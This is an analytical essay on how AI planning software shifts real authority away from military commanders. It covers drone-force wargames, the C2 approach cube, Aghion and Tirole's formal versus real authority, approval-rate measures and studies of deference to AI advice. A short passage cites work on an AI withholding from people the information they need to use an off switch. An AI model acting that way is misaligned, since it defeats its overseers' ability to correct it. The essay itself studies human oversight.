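4. The software groups the drones, simulates how each group would do, and proposes one or more courses of action. Each specifies the drones, tactics and movements for every task.
5. She and her staff check the proposals against her strategy. She chooses one, or changes the tasks and runs the software again.
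6. Her staff send out the orders. Once people trust the software, it would send them itself. The drones report when they finish, when they can't finish, or when they meet something she asked to hear about.

Clark and colleagues compared the bidding to a ride-hailing app, which sends a passenger the suitable car that can arrive soonest. They did not want software that invented its own tasks and approved its own plans.

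In step 2, the software would make part of the choice of C2 approach. If jamming cut communications between the two halves of the valley, the software would split the force into cells, each with its own commander, based on who could still communicate with whom. A Spanish captain might be put in charge of twenty-five drones because the software had calculated that her radio still worked. The cube would show the force's new position but not who or what had moved it.

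### Who decided in the wargames

Clark and colleagues tried the arrangement in three wargames set in about 2035. A "traditional" team planned by hand and used the forces the Pentagon expected to have. The "mosaic" team split into a command cell and three planning cells, which used a simplified stand-in for the software because no real version existed. Each turn, the stand-in auctioned the tasks in order of priority among the available units and offered three courses of action.

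The players accepted most of what the program proposed. If a planning cell disliked all three options, it could not write its own plan and had to change its task orders and run the program again. Clark and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because it kept players from relying on habits that an enemy could predict. The players therefore made the final decision every turn, but they could choose only from plans that the program had composed.

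The program also gave each plan a "figure of merit", which combined the plan's effectiveness against the enemy with how well it met the criteria in the task orders. According to Clark and colleagues, the figure was not a true measure of what the force could do, but the teams focused on it when they compared the three options. If a team always takes the highest-scoring plan, whoever wrote the scoring formula has largely made the choice.

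The players had some influence over the options. They could change the estimate of the enemy, the priorities, the balance between crewed and uncrewed units and the amount of surveillance, and see how the proposals changed. They often questioned unfamiliar combinations of units, and some asked how a proposed group would fight, which the stand-in couldn't explain. Still, they tended to accept the forces and tactics without much analysis. Clark and colleagues attributed this to the crudeness of the stand-in. That is plausible, but players might also accept a better system's plans without much analysis, because it might give them more to examine than they could get through in a turn.

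The mosaic team planned faster, and in the third and hardest game it was the only team to achieve its objective. But it had more planners than the traditional team, the enemy followed a script, and Clark and colleagues assumed that the technology would work. The games are therefore weak evidence that the arrangement would win a war. They are somewhat better evidence about who decides, because the rules for using the software limited the players' choices regardless of how the enemy behaved.

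### Three variants in the cube

To test whether the cube can describe such arrangements, suppose that Denmark, Poland and Spain have each contributed twenty of the sixty drones. Their joint commander could use the software in at least three ways:

- **Picking:** Central software proposes three plans an hour, and no drone flies until she picks one.
- **Veto:** Central software sends the drones out by itself within standing limits, such as never crossing the border. She has two minutes to stop each flight.
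- **Bidding:** There is no central software. Each drone carries its own program, or agent. When one agent sees a vehicle, all the agents exchange bids, and the best bidder goes. The commander set the limits a month ago and has given no orders since.

A training slide from the Institute for Defense Analyses describes the first axis of the cube as decision rights "within an entity or to the collective", as if the two readings were interchangeable. Alberts likewise thought the version for collectives could describe a single military, because its units differ in capabilities and freedom of action. But the two readings lead to different results for these drones.

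If the force is treated as one organisation, picking belongs near the hierarchical corner. The commander and the software make all the decisions, the drones interact only with the software, and each drone knows little beyond its own task. Veto belongs in the same place because decision rights, interactions and information are just as concentrated. If the commander fell asleep, however, the drones would keep flying under veto but not under picking.

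If the agents count as decision-makers, as Alberts argued they should, bidding is near the opposite corner of the cube, because sixty agents share the right to decide who goes, exchange messages freely and see the same reports. If only people count, the commander is the only decision-maker, and bidding moves back to the hierarchical corner. An analyst can therefore place the same force at nearly opposite corners of the cube, depending on whom she counts.

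The interaction axis has a similar problem. In the CSBA wargames, each unit needed to reach only its neighbours, which relayed its messages. A radio log of the picking variant could therefore show drones exchanging messages with one another across the valley, although nearly every message was bound for the same program.

The three national contingents can also be treated as a collective. Under picking, each has ceded almost all its rights over its own drones, so the force is far along the first axis. But everything goes through the software, so the contingents hardly deal with one another, and they receive little information from the others' cameras. This approach is off the diagonal, and it doesn't fit anywhere on the ordered chain of five reference approaches described by FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute.

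The same force can therefore be described as a single organisation with an ordinary hierarchy or as a collective in which power is unevenly distributed. Both descriptions are accurate, because power is concentrated and three nations gave it up. The collective description is more useful to a Danish minister who wants to know what powers her country has given up, while the single-organisation description is more useful to an enemy deciding what to attack.

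Veto again has the same position as picking, except when each nation's own officer can stop flights by that nation's drones. In that case the nations have ceded less, and the force moves back along the first axis. The collective reading can therefore show whose veto it is, but not how long the officer has to use it or what happens if she does nothing.

| Variant | As one organisation | As a collective of three contingents |
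|---|---|---|
| Picking | Near the hierarchical corner | Off the diagonal: rights largely ceded, little contact, little shared |
| Veto | Same as picking | Same as picking, unless each nation has its own veto |
| Bidding, counting agents | Near the edge corner | Near the edge corner |
| Bidding, counting only people | Near the hierarchical corner | No contact or sharing among the contingents' officers |

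Bidding looks much like edge C2, because nobody assigns the tasks in advance, and drones gather around each sighting and disperse afterwards. One of SAS-143's preliminary hypotheses, listed in NATO's slides, is that large numbers of non-human entities could coordinate an operation through "emergent self-synchronization". In our valley, the drones could do this even if the Danish, Polish and Spanish officers hadn't spoken to one another for a week.

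Unlike the crews who chose to follow the Danish pilot, though, an agent has to go wherever the bidding rule sends it. Suppose the rule scores each drone from 0 to 1 on closeness and on battery charge, and calculates its bid as

bid = w × closeness + (1 − w) × battery

where w is the weight on closeness. One drone scores 0.8 for closeness and 0.3 for battery, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is 0.6, they bid 0.60 and 0.66, so the drone with the fuller battery goes. If w is 0.7, they bid 0.65 and 0.62, so the closer one goes. An engineer who changes w by a tenth has therefore changed the outcome for every similar pair of drones in the valley. She doesn't appear anywhere in the cube, because she sends no messages during the operation and chooses no drone herself.

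Nobody in a human edge organisation can change everyone's judgement at once like this. Bidding has the pattern of edge C2, but someone other than the participants has decided how they will all choose. The researchers would probably classify it as edge anyway, because they locate an approach by observed behaviour.

### Two identical headquarters

Even when everyone agrees to count software, the cube doesn't show whether people or programs fill the posts. Suppose two headquarters each have twelve posts with equal rights, and each post has the same rights, links and information as its counterpart in the other headquarters. Officers fill the posts in one headquarters, and programs fill them in the other. As with the traffic office that replaced its dispatchers with programs, the two headquarters occupy the same point in the cube on either reading.

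Replacing people with programs arguably shouldn't move an organisation in the cube, because the cube describes how work is divided, regardless of who or what does it. This neutrality also helps researchers test SAS-143's hypothesis about machines and agility, since an experimenter has to replace people with programs while keeping the approach the same. If the replacement itself moved the organisation in the cube, she couldn't tell whether the machines or the new approach had changed the results. The conceptual model in NATO's slides accordingly separates the mix of humans and machines from the options for the C2 approach.

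There is also some evidence that how work is divided can matter more than who does it. In the third CSBA wargame, returning players on the traditional team left more of the tactics to subordinate crews. The mosaic team's lead in simultaneous actions then narrowed, so delegating to people had apparently produced some of the same benefit as delegating to software. According to the Royal Australian Air Force, AI in the US Air Force's DASH 2 experiment on managing air battles produced more recommendations than people did, faster and with about the same accuracy. A commander who cares only about accuracy may not care which headquarters a recommendation came from.

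But the same evidence shows that the two headquarters would be hard to keep identical. As the traditional team's losses mounted, its planners went back to thinking about tactics, and their fifth turn took so long that they had no time to plan a sixth. In DASH 2 the AI produced more recommendations. If these lead to more messages, the two headquarters no longer have the same position on the interaction axis.

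The more serious objection is that the decision-rights axis doesn't show whether the posts judge independently. Both headquarters fall towards the peer-to-peer end of SAS-050's scale because each has twelve posts with equal rights. Suppose the twelve programs are copies of one another. A strike requires three posts to agree that a vehicle is a launcher, and each post, human or machine, has a one in ten chance of mistaking a certain kind of farm truck for one. The chance that all three make the mistake is one in a thousand for officers who judge independently, but one in ten for copies of the same program looking at the same picture. Officers who trained together won't be fully independent either, but they will probably differ more than copies do.

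A single update could also change the judgement of all twelve programs overnight, and an enemy might be able to do the same. Australian defence scientists Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Cyber C2* that C2 processes may themselves be part of cyberspace and therefore open to attack. The western headquarters has twelve holders of decision rights on its organisation chart but perhaps only one in practice.

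A defender of the cube could fairly reply that the two headquarters were never identical, because whoever controls the updates holds a decision right that nobody holds in the east. Recognising that right correctly moves the western headquarters towards the unitary end. But an analyst can find it only by asking who supplied the programs and how similar they are, since counting who exercises rights and who sends messages during an operation won't reveal it.

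On balance, the neutrality seems worth keeping, as long as nobody assumes that two organisations at the same position will behave alike. The analyst could record, alongside the coordinates, which posts software fills and which of those posts use the same program. That would distinguish the two headquarters without adding an axis.

### Plotting command and control separately

In the bidding variant, one person sets the limits and sixty agents do the rest, so a single position describes the force badly. Plotting command and control separately might fix this. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF Concept for Command and Control of the Future Force* (2019) offers a basis for the separation by proposing "Hierarchical Command – Agile Control" for the years after 2035. Command would mean the lawful authority to determine what subordinate forces should achieve. Control would mean coordinating forces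 towards those outcomes, which either people or machines could do.

Salmond and colleagues point out that existing Australian and NATO doctrine both define control as a kind of authority. Others use the word to mean directing, monitoring and correcting a course of action, which is closer to the engineering sense. Software can control drones in that engineering sense without holding any authority under military law.

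The Australian Defence Force illustrates the idea with air and missile defence. Normally, a mobile operations centre controls the fighters, radars and ships. If the enemy destroys it, the remaining units start controlling one another. If missiles then threaten the ships, the destroyer with the best view of the attack takes over until another unit is better placed. The commander sets the missions and their priorities throughout. If command and control were plotted separately, command would stay near the hierarchical corner, while control would move towards the edge corner and then part of the way back.

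Even control may need several positions in the approach space. The Australian concept gives each mission its own "layer" of control relationships, and one destroyer can belong to two layers. For example, the destroyer might coordinate missile defence while a patrol ashore directs its guns.

The Australian planners considered making command equally fluid but decided this would weaken its unity and clarity. They also argued that groups with agile control but no formal command, such as the Taliban, win tactically and then fail strategically. The Taliban took Kabul two years later, so that example gives little support for keeping command hierarchical. Clear accountability is still a good reason to do so.

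Plotting command and control separately makes the bidding variant easier to describe. Command falls near the hierarchical corner because one person sets the limits, while control falls near the edge corner because sixty agents allocate the tasks among themselves. An analyst can then see that the force resembles edge C2 only in its control.

The three dimensions still don't distinguish picking from veto, because both have concentrated command and concentrated control. The Australian Defence Force needed a separate list for such differences, and none of the cube's three axes corresponds to that list. A human "in the loop" must act before the machine can complete its task, as in picking. A human "on the loop" may stop or change what the machine does before it finishes, as in veto. A human who "starts the loop" sets the limits, switches the machine on and has no further part, as in bidding. The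 list also includes full human control.

Separate plots also require a clear boundary between command and control, which the Australian concept doesn't quite provide. In principle, command determines what to achieve and control determines how. But the planners wrote that both levels decide which units suit which missions, which is the main task of the CSBA software. The boundary also depends on rank, since destroying a bridge may be a general's means of isolating a valley and also the goal assigned to a pilot.

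The software's choice of method can also change what the force achieves. Suppose the commander orders a search of the whole valley, but all three of the software's plans put nearly every drone in the north. If she picks one because it has the best score, the software has in effect decided that the force won't search the south, even though she set the goal.

Finally, the Australian Defence Force holds that machines cannot command. If software started choosing the missions, an analyst using these definitions would have to call that control or report that nobody was commanding, so the plot for command could never show a machine. This makes sense as a rule about who must answer for an operation, but it cannot help an analyst find out whether people still direct one. The planners expected control relationships to become so complex that people would need an autonomous system to track them and suggest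 changes. Software would then help decide who controls whom in Australia's concept too.

### What still has no axis

Neither the original cube nor separate plots for command and control show who sets the options. Even ten drones that can each go to any of four places can be arranged in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. Most of these are foolish or nearly duplicate another, so the commander doesn't want to see them all. But if software shows her only three, it has already made most of the choice. Giving her all its information wouldn't fully return that choice to her if, like the wargame players, she still couldn't order a fourth plan.

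This omission is the easiest to repair, because composing the options can count as a separate decision right. An analyst could list "who may propose a plan" next to "who may approve it". In the wargames, the program would have the right to propose and the players the right to approve, and the players would also have some influence over the proposals through their task orders.

The consequences of a decision are harder to include because the axis for decision rights does not weight decisions by importance. If software sends drones to film barns 200 times in a night and the commander orders one missile strike, the software has made more than 99 per cent of the decisions, but few people would say that it was in charge of the valley. If the software orders the strike and the commander approves the filming, she has made nearly all the decisions but not the most important one. An analyst who counts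 decisions will get the wrong answer in both cases.

It also matters whether the commander can reverse an action, as she can when a drone is flying to the wrong barn but not once a missile has hit it. Clark and colleagues suggested that commanders might approve plans more quickly with a mosaic force, because they could change the tasks or regroup the units after an operation had begun. That is reasonable for a search but less reassuring when the plan uses up the units. In the wargames, players treated the smaller units as expendable once deployed.

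Even when a decision is reversible, someone must have time to reverse it. A veto variant that gives the commander two minutes has the same position in the cube as one that gives her two seconds. The number of decisions also matters. If the software launches thirty flights an hour and she needs three minutes to check each one, she can check at most twenty of them, however long the veto period is. In 2018, NATO's SAS-143 researchers asked whether people would be able to intervene in time but had no answer. Waiting for a person is also risky because, as Clark and colleagues noted, units may move away, lose contact or be destroyed while a commander is still reviewing the plans.

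Consequence, reversibility and time to intervene would be more useful as extra columns in the table of decisions than as extra axes. They belong to particular decisions, and an average for the whole force would mix the one missile strike with 200 flights to film barns. In the table, an analyst could see that the strike is deadly and irreversible and that the commander has nine seconds to stop it.

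## Measuring the authority machines hold in practice

A table of decisions can record that a commander has nine seconds to stop a strike, but not whether she usually knows enough in that time to judge which strikes to stop. Aghion and Tirole (1997) draw this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, calling the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors but control little of what it does. The scout who reported only one of three tracks had real authority over the route but no formal authority over it.

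### Who settles the matter when the boss signs everything

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate choose one of several projects or do nothing. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and each of them puts some effort into learning more. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate learns what every project is worth with probability e. He then recommends the project he likes best, which may not be the one the superior would prefer.

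If she has formal authority and knows the projects, she picks her own favourite. If she doesn't know them and he does, she approves his proposal, because a guess of her own could go badly wrong and his favourite is usually worth something to her too. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. The subordinate's proposal therefore settles the matter with probability

(1 − E)e

even though she signs everything. If E is 0.3 and e is 0.8, she chooses in 30 per cent of cases, he chooses in 56 per cent, and nobody acts in the other 14. When she knows the projects and happens to want the one he proposed, the decision still counts as hers, since she would have overruled him if she had wanted another.

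The superior decides how hard to check, so E depends on her situation. She checks until a little more effort would cost more than it gains her:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

Here B is the value of her favourite project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from his favourite, and g′(E) is the added burden of checking slightly more. She checks more when the stakes are high and less when she trusts him. Aghion and Tirole also show that she checks each subordinate less when she has too many of them, and checks only superficially when a decision is urgent. A commander whose software launches thirty flights an hour is both overloaded and short of time.

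### Where a machine departs from the model

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate works less hard if he expects his boss to overrule him. A superior may therefore gain by giving away formal authority, or by taking on more subordinates than she can supervise. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best organisation is always overloaded, because subordinates try harder when the boss is too busy to interfere. Route-planning software runs the same search whether the commander rejects none of its plans or half of them, so an overloaded commander loses control without getting more initiative from the software.

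The subordinate also has his own motives, such as an easier job or a better career. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent has no such ambition, which makes it a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and its data. On this view, any gap between formal authority and actual control comes from the people who design and configure the agent. The engineer who changed the weight in the drones' bidding rule is an example, and "the machine's real authority" is partly hers. The argument fits less well if a system pursues aims that nobody intended. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies Aghion and Tirole's model to an AI that behaves strategically. A person needs information to use an off switch well, and such a system may have a reason to withhold that information.

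The most serious departure from the model is in how the commander gets her information. In the model, the superior and the subordinate each investigate for themselves, and a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it. A commander whose map, alerts and damage estimates all come from the planning software isn't investigating for herself. She may feel well informed, and say so on a questionnaire, while knowing only what the software selected. The software may also produce as tidy a plan from bad data as from good, so for a machine e = 1 means only that it always produces a proposal. Approving blindly is sensible in the model because a subordinate who makes a proposal is informed, and a commander can't assume that of the software.

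Finally, unlike the players in the CSBA wargames, a superior in the model who knows the projects is free to pick any of them.

The formula is still useful if E is defined more strictly, as the probability that the commander has enough independent knowledge to choose for herself and the means to act on it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a practical test for research teams that would also suit a headquarters. Under this test, human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it upwards.

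### A night's log of 400 decisions

As an invented example, suppose the software in the drone valley makes 400 proposals in one night. It sends out 320 camera flights without asking anyone. For 60 flights near the border, the commander has two minutes to veto, and she knows enough to judge one flight in ten. The remaining 20 proposals are strikes that need her approval, and she knows enough to judge half. The software always has a proposal, so e is 1 throughout.

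| Class | Decisions | E | Settled by the machine | Weight per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera flights, unreviewed | 320 | 0 | 320 | 1 |
| Border flights, with a veto window | 60 | 0.1 | 54 | 5 |
| Strikes, needing approval | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 50 |

The software has formal authority over only the camera flights, which are 320 of the 400, or 80 per cent. Its real share is (320 + 54 + 10)/400, or 96 per cent.

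A strike matters more than filming a barn, so the last column weights the decisions by importance. With these weights, the night's decisions total 320 + 300 + 1,000 = 1,620 points. The software's formal share is 320/1,620, or 20 per cent, and its real share is (320 + 270 + 500)/1,620, or 67 per cent.

So the same software on the same night holds 20, 67, 80 or 96 per cent of the authority, and other answers are defensible. The veto window closely resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate starts work without approval and the superior can stop him afterwards at some loss. If we count the 60 border flights as delegated, the software's formal share rises from 80 to 95 per cent, or from 20 to 38 per cent with the weights. A military lawyer might put the share at zero, because the commander can withdraw all these permissions at any time.

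The unweighted score also barely reflects the change most people would care about. Suppose the commander gets a second officer, and between them they can properly judge all 20 strikes. The software no longer settles any strikes, yet its real share only falls from 96 to 93.5 per cent. The weighted share falls from 67 to 36 per cent, which reflects the change better, but it depends on somebody's decision that a strike counts as much as 50 camera flights. If a strike counts as much as 500, the weighted real share on the original night is 53 per cent instead of 67.

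Any single score of this kind therefore depends at least as much on the analyst's conventions as on the force. A minister who wants to know whether people still control the strikes needs the row about strikes. An average can mislead even within a single row. An E of 0.1 for the border flights might mean that the commander picks six of the 60 at random, or that she picks the six that pass closest to the border. The second policy is much safer, though both get the same score.

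### Why a high approval rate proves so little

The example is weak because it assumes a value for E instead of measuring it. A real headquarters would have a log of what the commander approved and rejected, but that log may not be a reliable measure of her control.

In the simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the probability that both parties prefer the same one. If a machine always makes a proposal, the commander rejects it only when she knows the options and wants the other one. It follows that

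approval rate = 1 − E(1 − α)

Three very different commanders can then have the same approval rate.

| Commander | E | α | Approval rate | Settled by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything and nearly always agrees | 1 | 0.95 | 95% | 0% |
| Checks half and usually agrees | 0.5 | 0.9 | 95% | 50% |
| Checks one in ten and often disagrees | 0.1 | 0.5 | 95% | 90% |

The commander in the top row is firmly in charge, while the one in the bottom row would have disagreed half the time if she had checked. Nobody could use the log to tell them apart, because it records only the product of how often a commander checks and how often she would disagree, both of which are unknown.

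Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, also point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. But they conclude that a system whose recommendations people almost always approve has in effect taken over the decisions. That doesn't follow, as the top row shows. Their practical advice to record each rejection and the reason for it is better.

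An override rate is the same figure inverted, so it has the same defect. Aghion and Tirole list counting overrulings among the ways to measure real authority, but they warn that a subordinate may keep quiet about projects he knows the boss will refuse. Software tuned on past approvals would do something similar. The commander might approve its proposals because her preferences have shaped them, in which case the low override rate partly reflects her influence. A superior may also overrule people only on important matters, to build a reputation for leaving them alone otherwise. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping because the superior knows what she is allowing.

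### What experiments have found about deference

To separate agreement from deference, an experimenter needs to know what the person would have chosen without the machine. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with 50 prediction tasks, used two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, which can be calculated from any approval log. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people changed their first answer to match the AI's, so calculating it requires a record of that first answer.

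*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements on subjects including skin cancer, faked videos and misleading headlines. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. People's own judgement conflicted with correct advice in about 21 per cent of cases and with wrong advice in about 13 per cent. In these conflicts, they adopted the correct advice 34 per cent of the time and rejected the wrong advice 80 per cent of the time.

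We can estimate from these figures the approval rate that a log would have recorded. People and the AI agreed from the start in about 66 per cent of cases. People switched to the AI's answer in another 7 per cent where it was right and about 3 per cent where it was wrong. If those who agreed at the start kept their answers, the approval rate was about 76 per cent. The AI changed the answer in only about 10 per cent of cases, so the approval rate would have overstated its influence more than sevenfold.

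The overrides did not show good judgement either. People overrode the AI in about 24 per cent of all cases, and the AI was right in more than half of those. They rejected conflicting advice 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 66 per cent when it was right. The difference is small because they were mostly sticking to their first answer.

These results count against the idea that people always give in to machines. However, they may not apply to a headquarters, because the people in these comparisons had already made a judgement of their own. A commander who first learns of a launcher when the software shows her three ways to destroy it has no earlier judgement to stick to.

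The way a system presents its advice can also change how often people accept it without making them better at judging whether it is right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to assess the prices of used cars with an AI's help. The AI made one assessment from photographs and another from the car's specifications, then combined them. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments behind it. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, so agreement was no sign that the advice was more likely to be right.

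Participants who could see that the assessments agreed followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing that the assessments disagreed made no difference to what they did. The same might happen in the valley if the software displayed "camera and radar agree" beside each target. The approval rate would rise, and a reviewer might attribute the rise to better targeting even though only the display had changed. However, the online study concerned used-car prices, and officers who are accountable for deaths in air strikes may check the advice more carefully than its volunteers did.

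*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people scrutinised an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. A commander who already suspects the old quarry may approve a strike on it without noticing that the software relied on a week-old photograph. Even knowing her first answer would not fully show how much control she had, because she agreed with the plan without checking it.

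### Better measures and how to fool them

Review time is easy to record, but it can only show that a plan wasn't read, not that it was. An officer who approves a ten-page plan in four seconds hasn't read it, while one who takes four minutes may have studied it or been interrupted. A short review can also be reasonable when the software has earned some trust, since on Aghion and Tirole's account a sensible superior checks a trusted subordinate less. I would use a minimum plausible reading time to find approvals too fast to have been informed, and draw no conclusion from the rest.

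Changed decisions are more informative. To record them, the officer notes in a line or two what she would do before the software displays its plan, and the log shows whether she later switched. This takes time, and she may write the note without thinking once it becomes a chore. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement that always collects first answers. A person and the AI judge each case separately, their shared answer stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. Across the ten datasets, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. But it needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, and it did about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong, because people working alone often made the same mistakes as the AI. For strikes, where a wrong approval may be far worse than a wrong refusal, the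 gain in average accuracy is a poor reason to adopt the arrangement.

None of these measures covers the options the commander never saw. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to this case: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. To measure that authority, the software has to save the plans it discarded. In an exercise, analysts could then add a discarded plan, or one written by human staff, to the options and see how often commanders prefer it. They could also shuffle the scores beside the plans and see whether commanders still choose the plan with the top score.

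Trials with planted errors come closest to measuring E itself. Suppose analysts slip 20 flawed strike plans into a long exercise. The commander rejects 11 of them, or 55 per cent, and 5 per cent of the sound plans. If she always judges correctly when she knows enough, and otherwise rejects sound and flawed plans at the same rate, E is the difference between the two percentages, or 0.5. With only 20 planted errors, the true value could easily be 0.3 or 0.7. Commanders who expect a trap will also probably check plans more carefully than usual.

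The errors also have to be realistic, because catching an obvious one, such as tanks assigned to an air mission, proves very little about whether a commander would catch a subtle one. In Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, a US general describes the mistakes that planning software made in Air Force experiments as subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

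Analysts can measure the software's overall influence by withholding its advice on a random tenth of the problems in an exercise and comparing what commanders choose with and without it. The comparison captures any influence the software has through the options it presents, but does not show whether the influence was good. It also becomes less useful as commanders come to depend on the software, because those who have lost the habit of planning no longer choose as they would have if they had never used it.

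### Authority that moves without anyone moving it

All these measures start from a list of decisions, and that list can go out of date. Richard and colleagues argue that introducing agentic AI shifts all three dimensions of the C2 approach space at once, often without the organisation explicitly deciding to make that change. Agentic AI systems pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions, use software tools, remember earlier work and delegate tasks to other programs.

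The example for decision rights is a system that maintains the shared picture of the sea for a group of ships. It chooses which radars, aircraft and sonars to query, and so determines what information the commander can reason from. Patterns of interaction change when a coordinating program passes messages that staff officers used to exchange, because the checking they did in those conversations disappears. The distribution of information changes because the system stores information from one watch to the next. An officer coming on duty inherits its earlier inferences mixed with observations and can't tell which is which.

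The log of 400 decisions contains nothing of this kind. If the valley's software started choosing which cameras to consult before it proposed a strike, the strikes would still need approval and the software's formal share would stay at 80 per cent. But the commander would have less information that the software hadn't selected, so E might fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The software's weighted real share would then rise from 67 to 86 per cent, even though no one had changed a rule. An analyst therefore has to repeat the trials while the software is in service and check each time for new decisions to add to the list.

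Richard and colleagues reached their conclusions by reviewing 240 documented testing practices and interviewing about a dozen experts. They did no experiments, and their scenarios are illustrations, so the shift in all three dimensions is a well-argued prediction. Assessing whether people can supervise such systems would supply E, but they left that for later work, partly because it needs studies with human subjects.

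### What the American programmes have published

The United States is already introducing such systems. Its Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, announced a set of AI agents called Agent Network on June 25, 2026, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. The department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". It states that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain "in charge of every decision".

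That statement is about formal authority. The release promises rigorous testing and oversight but gives no figures on how often commanders reject an option, ask for another or see what the agents left out. Such figures may be hard to collect. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence official from outside the programme said that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge.

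The department has published numbers about its older systems, but they measure volume and speed. Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, testified to Congress that two of these systems had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks and had shortened targeting timelines. Those numbers could reflect careful review by a large staff or hardly any review.

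The US Air Force has released more detail about its DASH experiments, in which software companies build planning tools in a couple of weeks and battle managers try them out. The second round dealt with matching weapons to targets. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the final demonstrations measured "speed, quantity, and quality". The software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

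The last figure means that one person, spending ten seconds on each solution, would need nearly 17 hours to look through a single tool's output for that hour. Something has to discard almost all of it before an officer chooses, and if software does this, the officer chooses only from the small remainder. The Air Force doesn't draw this implication for authority.

The third round asked for whole courses of action. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97 per cent. Such impressive quality gives a sensible commander a reason to check less, which points towards more real authority for the machine. But a viable plan may still not be the one the commander would have wanted, and the viability figure doesn't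 measure how often that happened.

In May 2026 a larger experiment, MASH, linked three tools. The first identified possible targets, the second matched forces to them and the third generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team completed five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one. The director of the experiments told the outlet that he wanted computers to prepare the options and present commanders with the best "menu of decisions". Linking the tools makes real control harder. If a commander has a 50% chance of knowing enough to judge each of the three steps, and the chances are independent, she has a one-in-eight chance of being able to judge all three.

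The Air Force may have better evidence that it hasn't released. Its researchers collected data on workload and teamwork in the second round, though Henley gives no numbers. The experiments' design is also close to the right one. In the first round, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov, battle managers worked through one scenario without the new tools and then a similar one with them. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes the latest round, which again compared runs with and without the companies' software, using what an Air Force researcher called "process execution metrics". If half the crews tackled a problem with the tools and half without, and then swapped for the next problem, the Air Force could compare the crews' choices as well as their speed.
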